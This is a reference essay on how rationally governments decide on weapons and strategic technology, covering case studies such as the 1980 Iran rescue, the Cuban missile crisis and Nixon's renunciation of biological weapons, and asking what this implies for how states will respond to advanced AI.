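# How rational governments have been in strategic technology decisions, and what to assume about their response to advanced AI

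## What it means to call a government's decision rational

Political scientists have long studied how rational states are, meaning how well governments reason when they decide on war, armament and other matters where a mistake can endanger their security. Economics and psychology also bear on the question. It matters for forecasting because anyone predicting what a government will do when a new technology may change the balance of power, as nuclear weapons did in the 1940s and advanced artificial intelligence may do now, has to assume something about how that government reasons. A forecaster who assumes careful reasoning will expect a state to consider its rival's likely reply before it starts a weapons project, while one who assumes muddled reasoning will look more closely at habit, quarrels between agencies and who influences the leader.

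Calling a leader irrational can mean that he reasoned badly or that he chose something that would hurt his country, and a leader can do either without the other. Gluck (2023), in *What Makes a State Rational?*, recalls that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many people, including the former British prime minister Boris Johnson and the American senator Mitt Romney, thought Vladimir Putin was behaving irrationally. That description could have either meaning.

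### Process and result

A decision is rational by process if officials reached it by weighing evidence and alternatives well, whatever the outcome. It is rational by result if it turned out to serve the state's aims. Herbert Simon drew a similar distinction in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, calling behaviour procedurally rational when it is the outcome of "appropriate deliberation" and substantively rational when it suits given goals within the limits that circumstances impose. Substantive rationality is close to rationality by result, but a bet at excellent odds can be substantively rational even if it loses, while a losing bet is not rational by result.

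The two standards lead to different judgments of the American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in April 1980. Iranian militants had held 53 Americans since the previous November. According to the State Department's *After Action Report*, the commander of the rescue force met his subordinates at the Pentagon on 15 and 16 April to review the plan, its contingencies and its chances of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, approved the plan on the 16th, and President Jimmy Carter approved it that evening after a briefing. The mission began on 24 April with eight helicopters, and the planners had judged that it needed six. Three broke down, according to the newspaper report *‘Bad luck’ foiled rescue attempt*. With five left, the commander called off the mission at its desert staging point. During the withdrawal, a helicopter's rotor struck an aircraft full of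 fuel, and the explosion killed five airmen and three Marines, according to the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense.

Judged by its result, the mission was a disaster. A review group of six admirals and generals under Admiral James Holloway nevertheless concluded that the plan probably had the best chance of success in the circumstances and that "the decision to execute was justified" (as quoted by the Naval History and Heritage Command). No member dissented. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the group also found that more helicopters and better provision for bad weather would have raised the odds of success, that the force never held a full dress rehearsal, and that the Joint Chiefs had put the organisation together ad hoc. The Joint Chiefs had approved the plan and commissioned the review, which makes its favourable verdict somewhat less credible.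 Its criticisms are more credible, because the officers had little reason to invent them. The decision to go ahead looks sound given what Carter knew, but the preparation looks patchy.

Statistical evidence points to a loose link between how well governments make decisions and how well those decisions turn out. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, scored presidential decisions in 19 crises since the Second World War for seven symptoms of defective procedure, while outside experts rated how each crisis ended. More symptoms went with worse outcomes for American interests and more international conflict. Later evidence on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the best documented of the 19, exposed gaps in the sources behind the scores. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions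 from 1975 to 1993 and found that the deciding group's structure and its handling of information were both associated with outcomes, while stress and time pressure hardly mattered. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) covers every American case in a large crisis dataset. It found that the leader's traits, the advisory structure and the political context helped explain how much violence the United States used, even after controlling for the setting and the balance of power. But violence is not the same as failure, and correlations across a few dozen cases cannot rule out that easier problems produce both better procedure and better outcomes.

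### Expected utility, and who does the choosing

The usual formal standard for a good choice under uncertainty is expected utility. The decision-maker lists what might follow from each option, gives each outcome a probability and a value, multiplies the two, and adds up the products. The option with the highest total wins:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

where $a$ is an option, $s$ a possible outcome, $p$ its probability under that option and $u$ its value to the chooser. A 10% chance of losing 50, for instance, weighs as much as a certain loss of 5.

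Some scholars doubt that the method fits foreign policy. In *How States Think*, Mearsheimer and Rosato (2023) call a decision rational if it rests on credible theories and emerges from deliberation. They argue that nobody can establish the probabilities the method requires. Gluck replies that the international system is uncertain but not random. The United States does better to spend money on preventing terrorist attacks than on war games about a British landing in Massachusetts, because the attacks are more likely, even if that judgement is rough. This seems right. A minister who cannot say whether the probability of a danger is 10% or 20% may still know that it is far below 90%, and that is enough for most purposes.

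Expected utility works better as a check on reasoning than as a description of how people choose. Simon reviewed experiments in which subjects guessed the next symbol in a random sequence where 70% of the symbols were of one kind. Always guessing the common symbol gives 70% accuracy, but almost nobody did so. The only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists. Most people looked for patterns and guessed each symbol about as often as it appeared, which gives 58% accuracy (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). In some other experiments subjects ignored how reliable new evidence was, and in others they changed their minds far too little. Simon's explanation was that real problems require more calculation than anyone can do. A chess master, for example, seldom considers as many as 100 lines of play before a move, and stops when one looks good enough.

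Another difficulty is that the formula describes a single chooser with one set of values. The rational-actor model applies it to governments by treating a state as a single agent that chooses the option that best serves its aims. But a government is a collection of agencies, whose preferences may not combine into one consistent ranking. Suppose a defence ministry prefers a crash programme (a project funded and staffed to reach a capability as fast as possible) to a treaty, and a treaty to waiting. The treasury ranks the treaty first, then waiting, then the programme. The foreign ministry ranks waiting first, then the programme, then the treaty. If they vote on two options at a time, the programme beats the treaty, the treaty beats waiting, and waiting beats the programme, each by two to one. Each ministry's preferences are consistent, but the government has no first choice, and what it does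 may depend on the order of the agenda.

Agencies also carry out decisions in their own ways, which a model of government as a single agent leaves out. Graham Allison's well-known models, built on routines and bargaining, are partly meant to account for this. In the Iran rescue, the services had several arrangements for carrying out the president's one plan. According to an internal critique published by the State Department, the Navy never named a commander for its part of the force, nobody settled the role of an Air Force general brought in to advise on air operations, and the officer in charge on the scene got the job too late to plan or rehearse.

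### Five questions for every case

Governments seldom write down the probabilities and values behind a decision, so historians can rarely check whether they calculated correctly, but some record of how they decided usually survives. The following sections apply the same five questions to each case. The questions were written for this reference, though they overlap with older lists such as the seven symptoms that Herek and colleagues used.

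1. Was the aim clear?
2. Did officials seek evidence and weigh it?
3. Did they compare alternatives?
4. Did those in charge hear dissent?
5. Did they revise the decision when the evidence changed?

The Iran rescue does fairly well on these. The aim was to get the hostages out alive without starting a war. Planners held back until March partly because they lacked reliable information on where the hostages were. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation*, they studied several alternatives before choosing helicopters, and kept the force small because news of a larger one was more likely to leak, though this is the department's defence of its own work after the event. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, argued against the mission and resigned over it, so Carter had heard the case for waiting. But secrecy kept out other critics who might have asked about the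 spare helicopters. The planners had also allowed for revision by setting a minimum number of aircraft in advance, and the commander stopped when he had fewer.

A government can pass all five tests and still be wrong. It can also fake a pass on some of them, for example by writing an options paper in which two of the three options are absurd.

### A crash programme, worked through

A simple calculation shows how officials who reason well from the same intelligence can still disagree. A government fears that a rival is racing towards a decisive weapon, and it can start a crash programme at a cost of $C$. The programme may provoke the rival, and the expected harm from that is $R$. The rival is already racing with probability $p$, and the harm from losing the race would be $L$. If there is a race, the programme lowers the probability of losing it by $d$.

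Call the chance of losing a race without the programme $q$. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of $pqL$. The programme has an expected cost of $C + R + p(q-d)L$. The second figure is smaller than the first when $C + R$ is less than $pdL$, so $q$ drops out and the programme pays if

$$p > \frac{C+R}{d \times L}$$

Suppose the programme costs 2 and defeat does harm worth 100, in whatever units the government chooses, and the programme cuts the chance of losing by 50 percentage points, so $d$ is 0.5. If provocation does no harm, the threshold is 2/50, or 4%. If it does harm worth 10, the threshold is 12/50, or 24%.

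| Cut in the chance of losing ($d$) | Threshold if $R$ = 0 | Threshold if $R$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 20% | never pays (120%) |

Suppose two officials have read the same files and both put the chance that the rival is racing at 15%. They also agree that $d$ is 0.5, so they value the programme's protection at 0.15 × 0.5 × 100, or 7.5. The first thinks the rival made its plans long ago and will not react, so she compares 7.5 with a cost of 2 and recommends building. Her colleague expects a reaction, so he compares 7.5 with a cost of 12 and recommends waiting. Neither has made a mistake. They disagree about what the rival would do later, so more spying on its present laboratories would not necessarily settle the disagreement.

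High stakes alone do not justify a crash programme, because much of the harm in provoking a rival comes from the risk of starting a race and losing it, and that harm grows with $L$ too. If $R$ stayed at 10, raising $L$ from 100 to 1,000 would lower the threshold from 24% to 2.4%. But if the programme would raise the chance of a race by 40 percentage points, and would still leave the government a one in four chance of losing, then $R$ is 0.4 × 0.25 × $L$. That is 10 when $L$ is 100 and 100 when $L$ is 1,000. In the second case the threshold is 102/500, or just over 20%, and it stays above 20% however large $L$ becomes.

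### Judging after the event

Suppose the government takes the first official's advice and she is right that the rival does not react. She estimated an 85% chance that the rival was not racing, so historians will probably find that a costly programme was aimed at a race that did not exist. They will be inclined to say that anyone could have seen there was no race.

Psychologists call this inclination hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they think it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, found that people who learned the outcome of an event rated that outcome as more likely, mostly without noticing the effect, and overestimated what others had known beforehand. Before President Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to estimate the probability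 of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards they asked the same students to recall their estimates. About three-quarters tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The opposite error, remembering lower probabilities for events they thought had not happened, was much weaker.

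The size of hindsight bias is less certain than its fame suggests. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 paper, of which one, with 890 participants, succeeded and two failed. However, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports the bias in many settings outside the laboratory, including legal judgement and historical analysis. Meuer and Oeberst (2022) note that it can also appear in written sources such as Wikipedia articles.

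Outcome bias is a related error, and perhaps the worse one here. People rate a decision lower because it ended badly, even when they know exactly what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, studied it with medical decisions and money gambles. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first of those experiments with 692 people and found a large effect of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

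Hindsight bias weakens the studies that link process to results. Schafer and Crichlow scored the quality of each process from case studies, whose writers generally knew the outcome. If those writers described the meetings before a fiasco more harshly, some of the correlation reflects their descriptions rather than the quality of the process. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. Historians can do this by relying mainly on documents dated before the outcome, such as intelligence estimates and minutes, and much less on memoirs.

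Research on strategic technology decisions probably suffers from a severe selection effect, meaning that the cases studied are not typical of all cases. Suppose a government takes 100 major decisions, 80 of them well, and historians write about three-quarters of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones. They would cover 15 failures and 8 successes, so someone who read all their work would put the failure rate at 65% when it is really 20%. These figures are invented, but the direction of the bias is plausible, because few people write books about a weapon that a government sensibly declined to build. Secrecy has the opposite effect in some cases, because it hides failures.

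Crises get the same extra attention. Hermann (1969) complained that studies of crises did not add up to general knowledge because interest shifted to each new crisis as it came. Scholars who defend the reasoning of states also have a selection problem. Gluck notes that many people had called the decisions in Mearsheimer and Rosato's ten main cases of rational conduct irrational. If Mearsheimer and Rosato are right, those ten decisions were misjudged, but we still don't know how often states reason well.

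The tilt towards crises matters a good deal for technology decisions, because a government usually chooses a weapon or a research programme over months or years. That leaves time to commission studies and change course, but also time for agencies to entrench themselves. Schafer and Crichlow found that stress and time pressure had little bearing on outcomes, which gives some reason to apply lessons from crises to slower choices. However, their finding rests on 31 decisions, none later than 1993.

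## The case that states mostly reason well

*How States Think*, by Mearsheimer and Rosato, is the fullest recent defence of the view that most states are rational most of the time. Both belong to the realist school, which explains world politics mainly by states' pursuit of power and security.

UnHerd's *The Russian invasion was a rational act* (2023), an extract from the book, argues that the opposite view owes much to two confusions. People judge a decision by its result, and they assume a rational decision must be a decent one, although a government can think clearly and still do something murderous.

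Their positive argument starts from incentives. National security officials know little for certain and may lose their country if they are wrong. Law & Liberty's *Adding Aristotle to Foreign Policy* reports that Mearsheimer and Rosato think this gives officials strong reasons to figure out how the world works before they act. Experiments in which volunteers answer questions for a small reward reveal little about people in that position. Mearsheimer and Rosato add that if irrationality were normal, nobody could understand or predict what states do. This second argument is weaker, because people can make mistakes in regular, predictable ways.

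### Credible theories and real debate

Their test has two parts, a credible theory and deliberation. A theory here is an explanation of cause and effect in international politics, such as the realist claim that states join forces against whichever power grows too strong. A theory is credible if its assumptions are realistic, its logic is consistent and the historical record supports it.

According to Aaron MacLean's review of the book, *Realism meets reality* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023), Mearsheimer and Rosato count as credible the main varieties of realism, several liberal theories (for example, that democracies do not fight each other or that trade discourages war) and some constructivist theories, which stress ideas and identities. They reject racial theories and a few current academic ones. They consider the domino theory, which held that one country's fall to communism would bring down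 its neighbours, credible in the 1950s and 1960s but not later.

Gluck describes three forms that deliberation can take. Officials may agree from the start, argue until they agree, or keep disagreeing until someone with authority decides. Any debate has to be free of lying, coercion and the withholding of information. In *Jak myślą państwa*, the Polish edition of their book, Mearsheimer and Rosato (2024) add that a rational process examines the available options systematically and a rational individual stays open to new information.

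This test comes close to covering evidence, alternatives, dissent and revision. But a cabinet whose members all agree at the outset can pass it without hearing a single objection, even though such a cabinet most needs to hear one.

### Fourteen decisions

Mearsheimer and Rosato defend ten decisions as rational, five about grand strategy (a state's long-term plan for its security) and five made during crises. They concede that four others were not rational.

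| | Defended as rational | Conceded as not rational |
|---|---|---|
| Grand strategy | Germany's policy towards France, Russia and Britain before 1914; Japan's towards the Soviet Union before the Second World War; France's towards Nazi Germany; American "liberal hegemony" after the Cold War; the enlargement of NATO under Bill Clinton | Germany's naval build-up before 1914; Britain's "no liability" policy before the Second World War |
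| Crises | Germany's decision for war in 1914; Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941; Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941; the American settlement of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962; the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 | The American-backed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961; the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 |

Mearsheimer and Rosato apply their test to Germany before 1914 and find both a credible theory, the balance of power, and deliberation. German commanders saw France enlarging its army and Russia rebuilding after its defeat by Japan in 1905, and they reasoned that they should attack France first and then Russia. According to Law & Liberty, the commanders exchanged and refined memoranda, and several government departments contributed. On NATO enlargement, Mearsheimer and Rosato find that realists and liberals argued freely until Clinton made the choice.

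Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted enough battleships to make a war with Germany too risky for Britain. Mearsheimer and Rosato judge this "risk strategy" nonrational, as the Independent Institute's review confirms, but they judge the same government's war planning in the same years rational.

Britain's "no liability" policy meant refusing to commit an army to a war on the continent. Mearsheimer and Rosato count it as a failure because, they say, Neville Chamberlain pursued it out of horror of another land war and shut down debate. They do not attribute the Munich agreement of 1938 to the same fault. By then the cabinet had left the army unfit to fight in Europe, which made appeasement more understandable.

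They fault both the theories behind the invasion of Iraq and the debate that preceded it. The Bush administration expected democracy to take root once American troops removed a dictator, and then to spread through the region. By their count, as Law & Liberty reports, imposing democracy by force had worked in only 3% of American attempts since the Second World War. They also say Vice President Dick Cheney and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, blocked serious discussion of what would follow the fall of Baghdad.

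Only one of the 14 decisions, Germany's decision to build its fleet, was about building a weapon, and it is one of the four failures. The book therefore offers little direct support for optimism about technology decisions, though a single case cannot show that governments choose weapons badly.

### Objections and replies

Several reviewers think the book offers too little evidence that officials deliberated. Gluck points to France, where leaders decided after Munich to deter Germany and seek an alliance with Moscow. The book's account does not rule out that the prime minister, Édouard Daladier, and a few allies simply bullied their opponents. Gluck also finds that one of the book's shorter cases, on the American escalation in Vietnam, describes meetings but includes almost nothing about what anyone said in them. A review in Engelsberg Ideas describes an even thinner treatment of the 1950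 decision to cross into North Korea, a single paragraph that does not mention the American commander, Douglas MacArthur.

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies the psychology of leaders, made a similar complaint in *Foreign Affairs*. In *Thinking Like a State* (Mearsheimer, Rosato and Yarhi-Milo, 2023), a reply and rejoinder in the same magazine, Mearsheimer and Rosato answered that they had used a large body of historical scholarship, which reflects the archives, and that she had not named any document they missed. That is a fair point, but it does not answer the objection, because they claim that debate was free and so need to show who objected and what happened next.

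The objection is stronger for some cases than others. The historian Geoffrey Roberts (2023), who is largely sympathetic to the book, agrees that Soviet leaders together weighed the arguments for and against invading Czechoslovakia. But he also points out that Stalin, at the height of his power, took in briefings and outside views and then deliberated mostly alone. Roberts doubts that this made Stalin's foreign policy less rational than Leonid Brezhnev's.

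Gluck and Yarhi-Milo also say that nobody could prove the claim false. Gluck argues that the case studies are too short to rule out other explanations, and Yarhi-Milo that the definition of rationality can't distinguish real deliberation from a performance of it. She notes that Mearsheimer and Rosato call the decision to invade Ukraine rational but not the decision to invade Iraq. Yet three days before the invasion of Ukraine, Putin held a televised meeting of his Security Council at which every member agreed with him, while before the Iraq war, Rumsfeld and the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, argued over the size of the force.

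Their evidence of deliberation in Moscow is weak. It consists mainly of a 2008 message from William Burns, then the American ambassador, that Russia's whole elite opposed Ukrainian membership of NATO, and an assurance by the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, that the normal decision-making process had worked. Shared opposition in 2008 does not show that anyone debated an invasion in 2022, and Lavrov had every reason to give that assurance. In the UnHerd extract, they concede that Putin relied on a handful of like-minded confidants.

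They do better on two other points. Yarhi-Milo had written that dissenting ministers and officers lost their posts, fled or disappeared. Mearsheimer and Rosato replied that Putin had not fired a single minister or top general, and her rejoinder did not address this. Their view that Putin acted on a recognisable theory also has some support. *Putin's Preventive War* argues that he probably believed Ukraine's entry into NATO would permanently shift the balance of power, and that he had little time left to prevent it at a reasonable cost. Russia may therefore pass the first half of the test, but the second half remains unproven.

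It is too strong to call Mearsheimer and Rosato's test unfalsifiable, since they apply it themselves and find that four governments fail. But they give no threshold for the many cases between open debate and silencing dissent, so two careful people could apply the test to Russia and disagree, with no obvious way to settle it.

Yarhi-Milo also argues that even sincere deliberation may not help much. She cites experiments by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues in which online respondents made foreign policy choices alone or in groups. The groups were no less biased than the individuals, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. Mearsheimer and Rosato's point about low stakes applies to these volunteers, but it applies less to the 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament surveyed by Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Yarhi-Milo. Those politicians' readings of a rival's signals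 varied with their general outlook on foreign policy and not with their experience. Neither study followed a cabinet through a real decision, but it is still up to Mearsheimer and Rosato to explain how a debate among biased people removes the bias, and they never do.

The idea of a credible theory also has problems. In his review for the Independent Institute, Zachary Yost asks who decides which theories count as credible. Mearsheimer and Rosato excuse believers in the domino theory because it looked plausible at the time, but they reject racial theories from the start, even though many scholars accepted them at the time. They also accept liberal theories that Mearsheimer had attacked as delusions in an earlier book. MacLean considers the definition circular, because theorists of international relations are defining rationality as the use of theories of international relations.

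This criticism still holds, and it may be the most damaging one for forecasting. Realism and liberalism often recommend opposite policies. If Clinton could rationally have enlarged NATO on liberal grounds, and just as rationally have refused on realist ones, knowing that he was rational does not help predict what he did. The same would be true of a government choosing between an arms control treaty and a crash programme.

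The broadest criticism concerns the step from ten cases to "most states". Kertzer (2024), in *How Political Psychologists Think*, argues that the book's conclusions go further than its evidence supports. He also says it misreads political psychologists, who have revised particular assumptions in models of choice without rejecting rationality altogether. His first objection could hold even if the second were wrong. Mearsheimer and Rosato (2024) replied in the same journal issue with *Homo Theoreticus*, defending their concepts and evidence and maintaining that the existing literature on rational states falls short.

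Mearsheimer and Rosato defend their small sample by saying that they chose hard cases. If even the decisions that scholars call irrational turn out to be rational, the rest should be too. But they also say that people call failures and crimes "irrational" whatever the thinking behind them. If so, being called irrational is not a sign that a decision was badly reasoned, and the ten cases are not especially hard. They could cite the finding of Herek and colleagues that poor procedure and bad outcomes tend to go together, but then they would have to admit that failure is some evidence of bad reasoning.

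### Nixon gives up biological weapons

President Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 was a decision about a technology, and it fits the optimistic view better than most of the book's own cases. The United States had been developing germ weapons since the Second World War. In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review of policy on chemical and biological arms. Nixon later said there had been no such review in over 15 years.

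Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered the study on 28 May in National Security Study Memorandum 59. Officials from several departments and agencies, including State, Defense and the CIA, worked on it until November. They compared keeping lethal biological weapons, keeping only incapacitating ones, and keeping none while limiting the programme to research. They also distinguished research that would include offensive work from purely defensive research, and gave arguments for and against each option.

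The military case for biological weapons was weak. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and the weather affects where they spread, so a commander could not rely on them in battle. The United States also did not need them for deterrence, because it could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Outside advisers, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, added that American work on them might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon also heard the opposing view from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep an offensive option.

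Nixon announced his decision on 25 November, a week after the National Security Council discussed the report. The United States would give up all biological weapons, lethal and incapacitating, and limit its research to defence. He warned that such weapons could cause global epidemics. The announcement left unclear whether it covered toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Toxins do not multiply or spread from person to person, so officials disagreed about whether they counted as biological or chemical weapons. Kissinger ordered another study, and in February 1970 Nixon renounced toxin weapons as well.

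The process does well on all five questions. Officials clarified a muddled policy, gathered technical evidence, compared real alternatives and heard dissent, and the government revisited the decision when it found a gap. The reasoning also holds up under the crash-programme calculation. Because the government already had a nuclear arsenal, a germ arsenal would have reduced the expected harm from a Soviet biological threat very little, so $d$ was close to zero and the threshold for building one was extremely high. Even firm evidence of a Soviet programme, which Moscow did expand in secret, would not necessarily have changed that conclusion.

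Giving up germ weapons was an easy choice in some ways, because few commanders had plans that depended on them. It also offered political relief to a government facing protests over tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and over the deaths of thousands of sheep near a nerve-agent testing ground in Utah in 1968. Nixon was more cautious about giving up weapons that the armed forces valued more. He kept chemical weapons as a deterrent but promised not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first, and his administration held that the promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides. The case shows that a government can reason well about a weapon, but it is weak evidence of how governments reason when giving one up would be a serious loss.

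### The argument for hope

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, asked whether the world's elite decision-makers would handle the creation of human-level AI well without special efforts by people worried about it. He set out an "argument for hope" that they would, crediting its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, who did not necessarily endorse the details. Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument himself and warned that it was rough and not deductively valid.

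The argument runs as follows.

1. If visible signals precede human-level AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals probably will precede it.
3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If they do, they will handle the creation of AI well.

For the first premise, Muehlhauser cited the effective response to asteroid risk and the large sums countries spend on climate change. He added that selfishness might encourage more caution about AI than about the climate, since an AI disaster would harm the people who caused it. For the second, he pointed out that performance in fields such as computer vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly, and that new ideas often need years of adjustment before they work well. For the fourth, he suggested that leaders could identify the best experts by simple signs such as Nobel prizes, and that early AI systems could help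 solve the safety problems of later ones.

This did not reassure him much. He wrote that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and he put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%. He also thought that any safety measures elites took would probably be insufficient.

The argument weakens with each step it requires. Suppose there is a 90% chance of visible signals, just above what Muehlhauser allowed, an 80% chance that elites then act, and an 80% chance that their measures then work. The chance that all three happen is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%, so someone who finds every step likely should still be only mildly confident in the whole chain. This is not an estimate of the chance of a good outcome, because only the first figure is based on Muehlhauser's and AI might turn out safe for other reasons.

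The appeal to selfishness is also doubtful. A country or company that slows down for safety bears the losses itself but shares the benefit with everyone, much as with climate change. A weakness of the fourth premise is that methods that control AI systems of roughly human ability may stop working on far more capable ones, and sensible officials could conclude from the methods' early success that they had done enough.

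Even if Mearsheimer and Rosato were right about everything, their case would not be enough to support that premise. They defend how states decide and accept that well-reasoned policies often fail, but the argument for hope holds only if the policies work. It also requires governments to judge an unfamiliar technology correctly, while the decisions in *How States Think* mostly depended on judging other governments. MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), the claim that states will deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, depends more on the older skill of judging other governments.

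## The case that states fail in predictable ways

Scholars who doubt that states reason well mostly argue that governments repeat the same kinds of mistake, not that they act at random. Anyone who knows how agencies work and how officials misjudge evidence could then partly predict those mistakes. If these scholars are right, high stakes do not make officials careful enough, and Mearsheimer and Rosato's argument from incentives fails.

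### One blockade, three explanations

The political scientist Graham Allison built the best-known version of this case around one decision, the American blockade of Cuba. On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites on the island. President John F. Kennedy gathered his advisers in a group called the ExCom, and on 22 October he announced a naval "quarantine" of offensive military equipment bound for Cuba. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained that choice in three ways.

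Under the rational-actor model, the United States was a single agent looking for the best way to get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba. It had six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike and a blockade. Diplomacy would give the Soviets time to make the missiles operational. An invasion would mean fighting about 20,000 Soviet troops. An air strike would kill Russians and might miss some of the missiles. On this view, the blockade was the sensible choice because it was firm without being violent, took place in waters where the American navy was far stronger, and let the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, avoid a clash by keeping his ships away.

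Allison then explained the same decision by routine. An agency can coordinate hundreds of people only if they follow standard procedures, so what a government can do at short notice depends on what its agencies have already practised. Most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, at first liked the idea of a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force already had plans for dealing with Castro, and it presented a much larger attack of at least 500 sorties that also covered airfields, storage depots and artillery. It had classed the missiles as "mobile" and ruled out a small strike without studying it closely. On 21 October the general in charge of its tactical forces told Kennedy that even a surgical strike was not certain to destroy more than 90% of them. On this account, Kennedy chose the blockade partly because the "mobile" label in the military plan was misleading. A week later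 civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days, and the small strike became a serious option again.

Routine also affected when Kennedy had to choose. A CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a missile on 12 September, but the report did not reach headquarters until the 21st, two days after the intelligence chiefs had met and concluded that Moscow would not send offensive missiles. On 4 October a committee approved a flight over western Cuba. The successful flight came ten days later, after the Air Force and the CIA had argued about whose pilots should fly it.

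Allison's remaining explanation was bargaining: officials with different jobs want different things, and policy results from the contest between them. Kennedy had been politically vulnerable on Cuba since the failed Bay of Pigs landing of 1961, and the Republicans had announced that Cuba would be the main issue in the 1962 congressional elections. He had spent September publicly denying that the Soviets were doing anything provocative there, and his adviser McGeorge Bundy was still denying it on television on the day the U-2 took its photographs. Doing nothing would therefore have badly damaged Kennedy politically at home, whatever its strategic merits. Within the ExCom, the Joint Chiefs pressed for an air strike. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, came to favour a blockade, as did the president's brother Robert, without whom Kennedy had taken no major security decision since the Bay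 of Pigs.

The routine and bargaining accounts are both organisational models, and they are partly compatible with the rational model. Kennedy could weigh six options carefully and still be choosing from a list that the Air Force had distorted. The routine account is the most useful for forecasting because it makes the definite prediction that a government will do tomorrow roughly what its agencies are doing today. Agencies also protect their position. When the first Kennedy budget gave the Air Force about 4% more money but a smaller share of military spending, the Air Force protested loudly.

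Later work has criticized Allison's models. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined their internal logic and concluded that all three needed substantial reformulation. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* argued that the 1999 revised edition of Allison's book still did not explain the crisis. Some of Allison's evidence was also weak. He suspected that the Navy had left its ships where they were after Kennedy ordered the blockade line closer to Cuba, but he admitted that his reconstruction was somewhat speculative. He also wrote before the public learned that Kennedy had secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, an exchange that his rational account treats as rejected.

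A deeper problem is that the models can explain too much. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, any outcome could be the choice of a rational agent with suitable goals and beliefs, or the result of bargaining. The remedy is to make predictions before the event. The routine model is better suited to this because observers can often find out an agency's budget, equipment and procedures in advance, whereas the details of a bargain usually come out years later.

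### How officials misread rivals

Even a united government with obedient agencies could fail through misperception, which means basing a decision on a false belief about a rival's abilities or intentions. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed a list of common errors of this kind, supported by psychology experiments and historical examples.

The most basic error is to fit new evidence to an existing belief. In one experiment, people took longer to recognise playing cards printed in the wrong colour, such as a red spade, and some at first mistook them for normal cards. Evidence about another state's intentions is usually far more ambiguous than a playing card, and the other state may be trying to deceive. An official who expects hostility can read almost any move as hostile, and then count it as further support for that belief.

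Jervis thought it was sometimes rational to fit new evidence to existing beliefs. Nobody can interpret facts without some theory, and a scientist who gave up a good theory at every odd result would make no progress. He argued that Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action to his own beliefs much as Neville Chamberlain did, and that Churchill's beliefs happened to be right. Still, Jervis thought that officials and scholars more often err by holding on to a view too long than by dropping it too soon.

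Jervis gives the example of Soviet ships with unusually large hatches that sailed to Cuba riding high in the water, which suggested a light, bulky cargo such as missiles. Allison found that American shipping analysts had noticed this and had even worked out that the cargo must be bulky, though Jervis supposed that only someone trying to prove that Moscow would take great risks would have noticed. The analysts also knew that the Soviets were short of ships, so they didn't see the use of these ones as a special signal. They fitted what they noticed to what they already believed, which supports Jervis's general point better than his version of the story does.

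Officials also tend to see a rival as more united than it is. They see the quarrels and muddle in their own government but only the finished policy of the other one, so they look for a plan behind it. In effect they apply the rational-actor model to other governments and an organisational model to their own. In 1918, for instance, the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had talked mostly to the foreign minister, who belonged to the minority in his government that favoured doing so.

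Officials also misjudge their influence on rivals. When a rival does what they want, they overestimate their own part in it. Americans in revolutionary Russia, for example, protested to the Bolsheviks about several policies and took most of the credit when those policies changed. When a rival does something unwelcome, officials attribute it to the rival's own motives and overlook the possibility that the rival is reacting to them.

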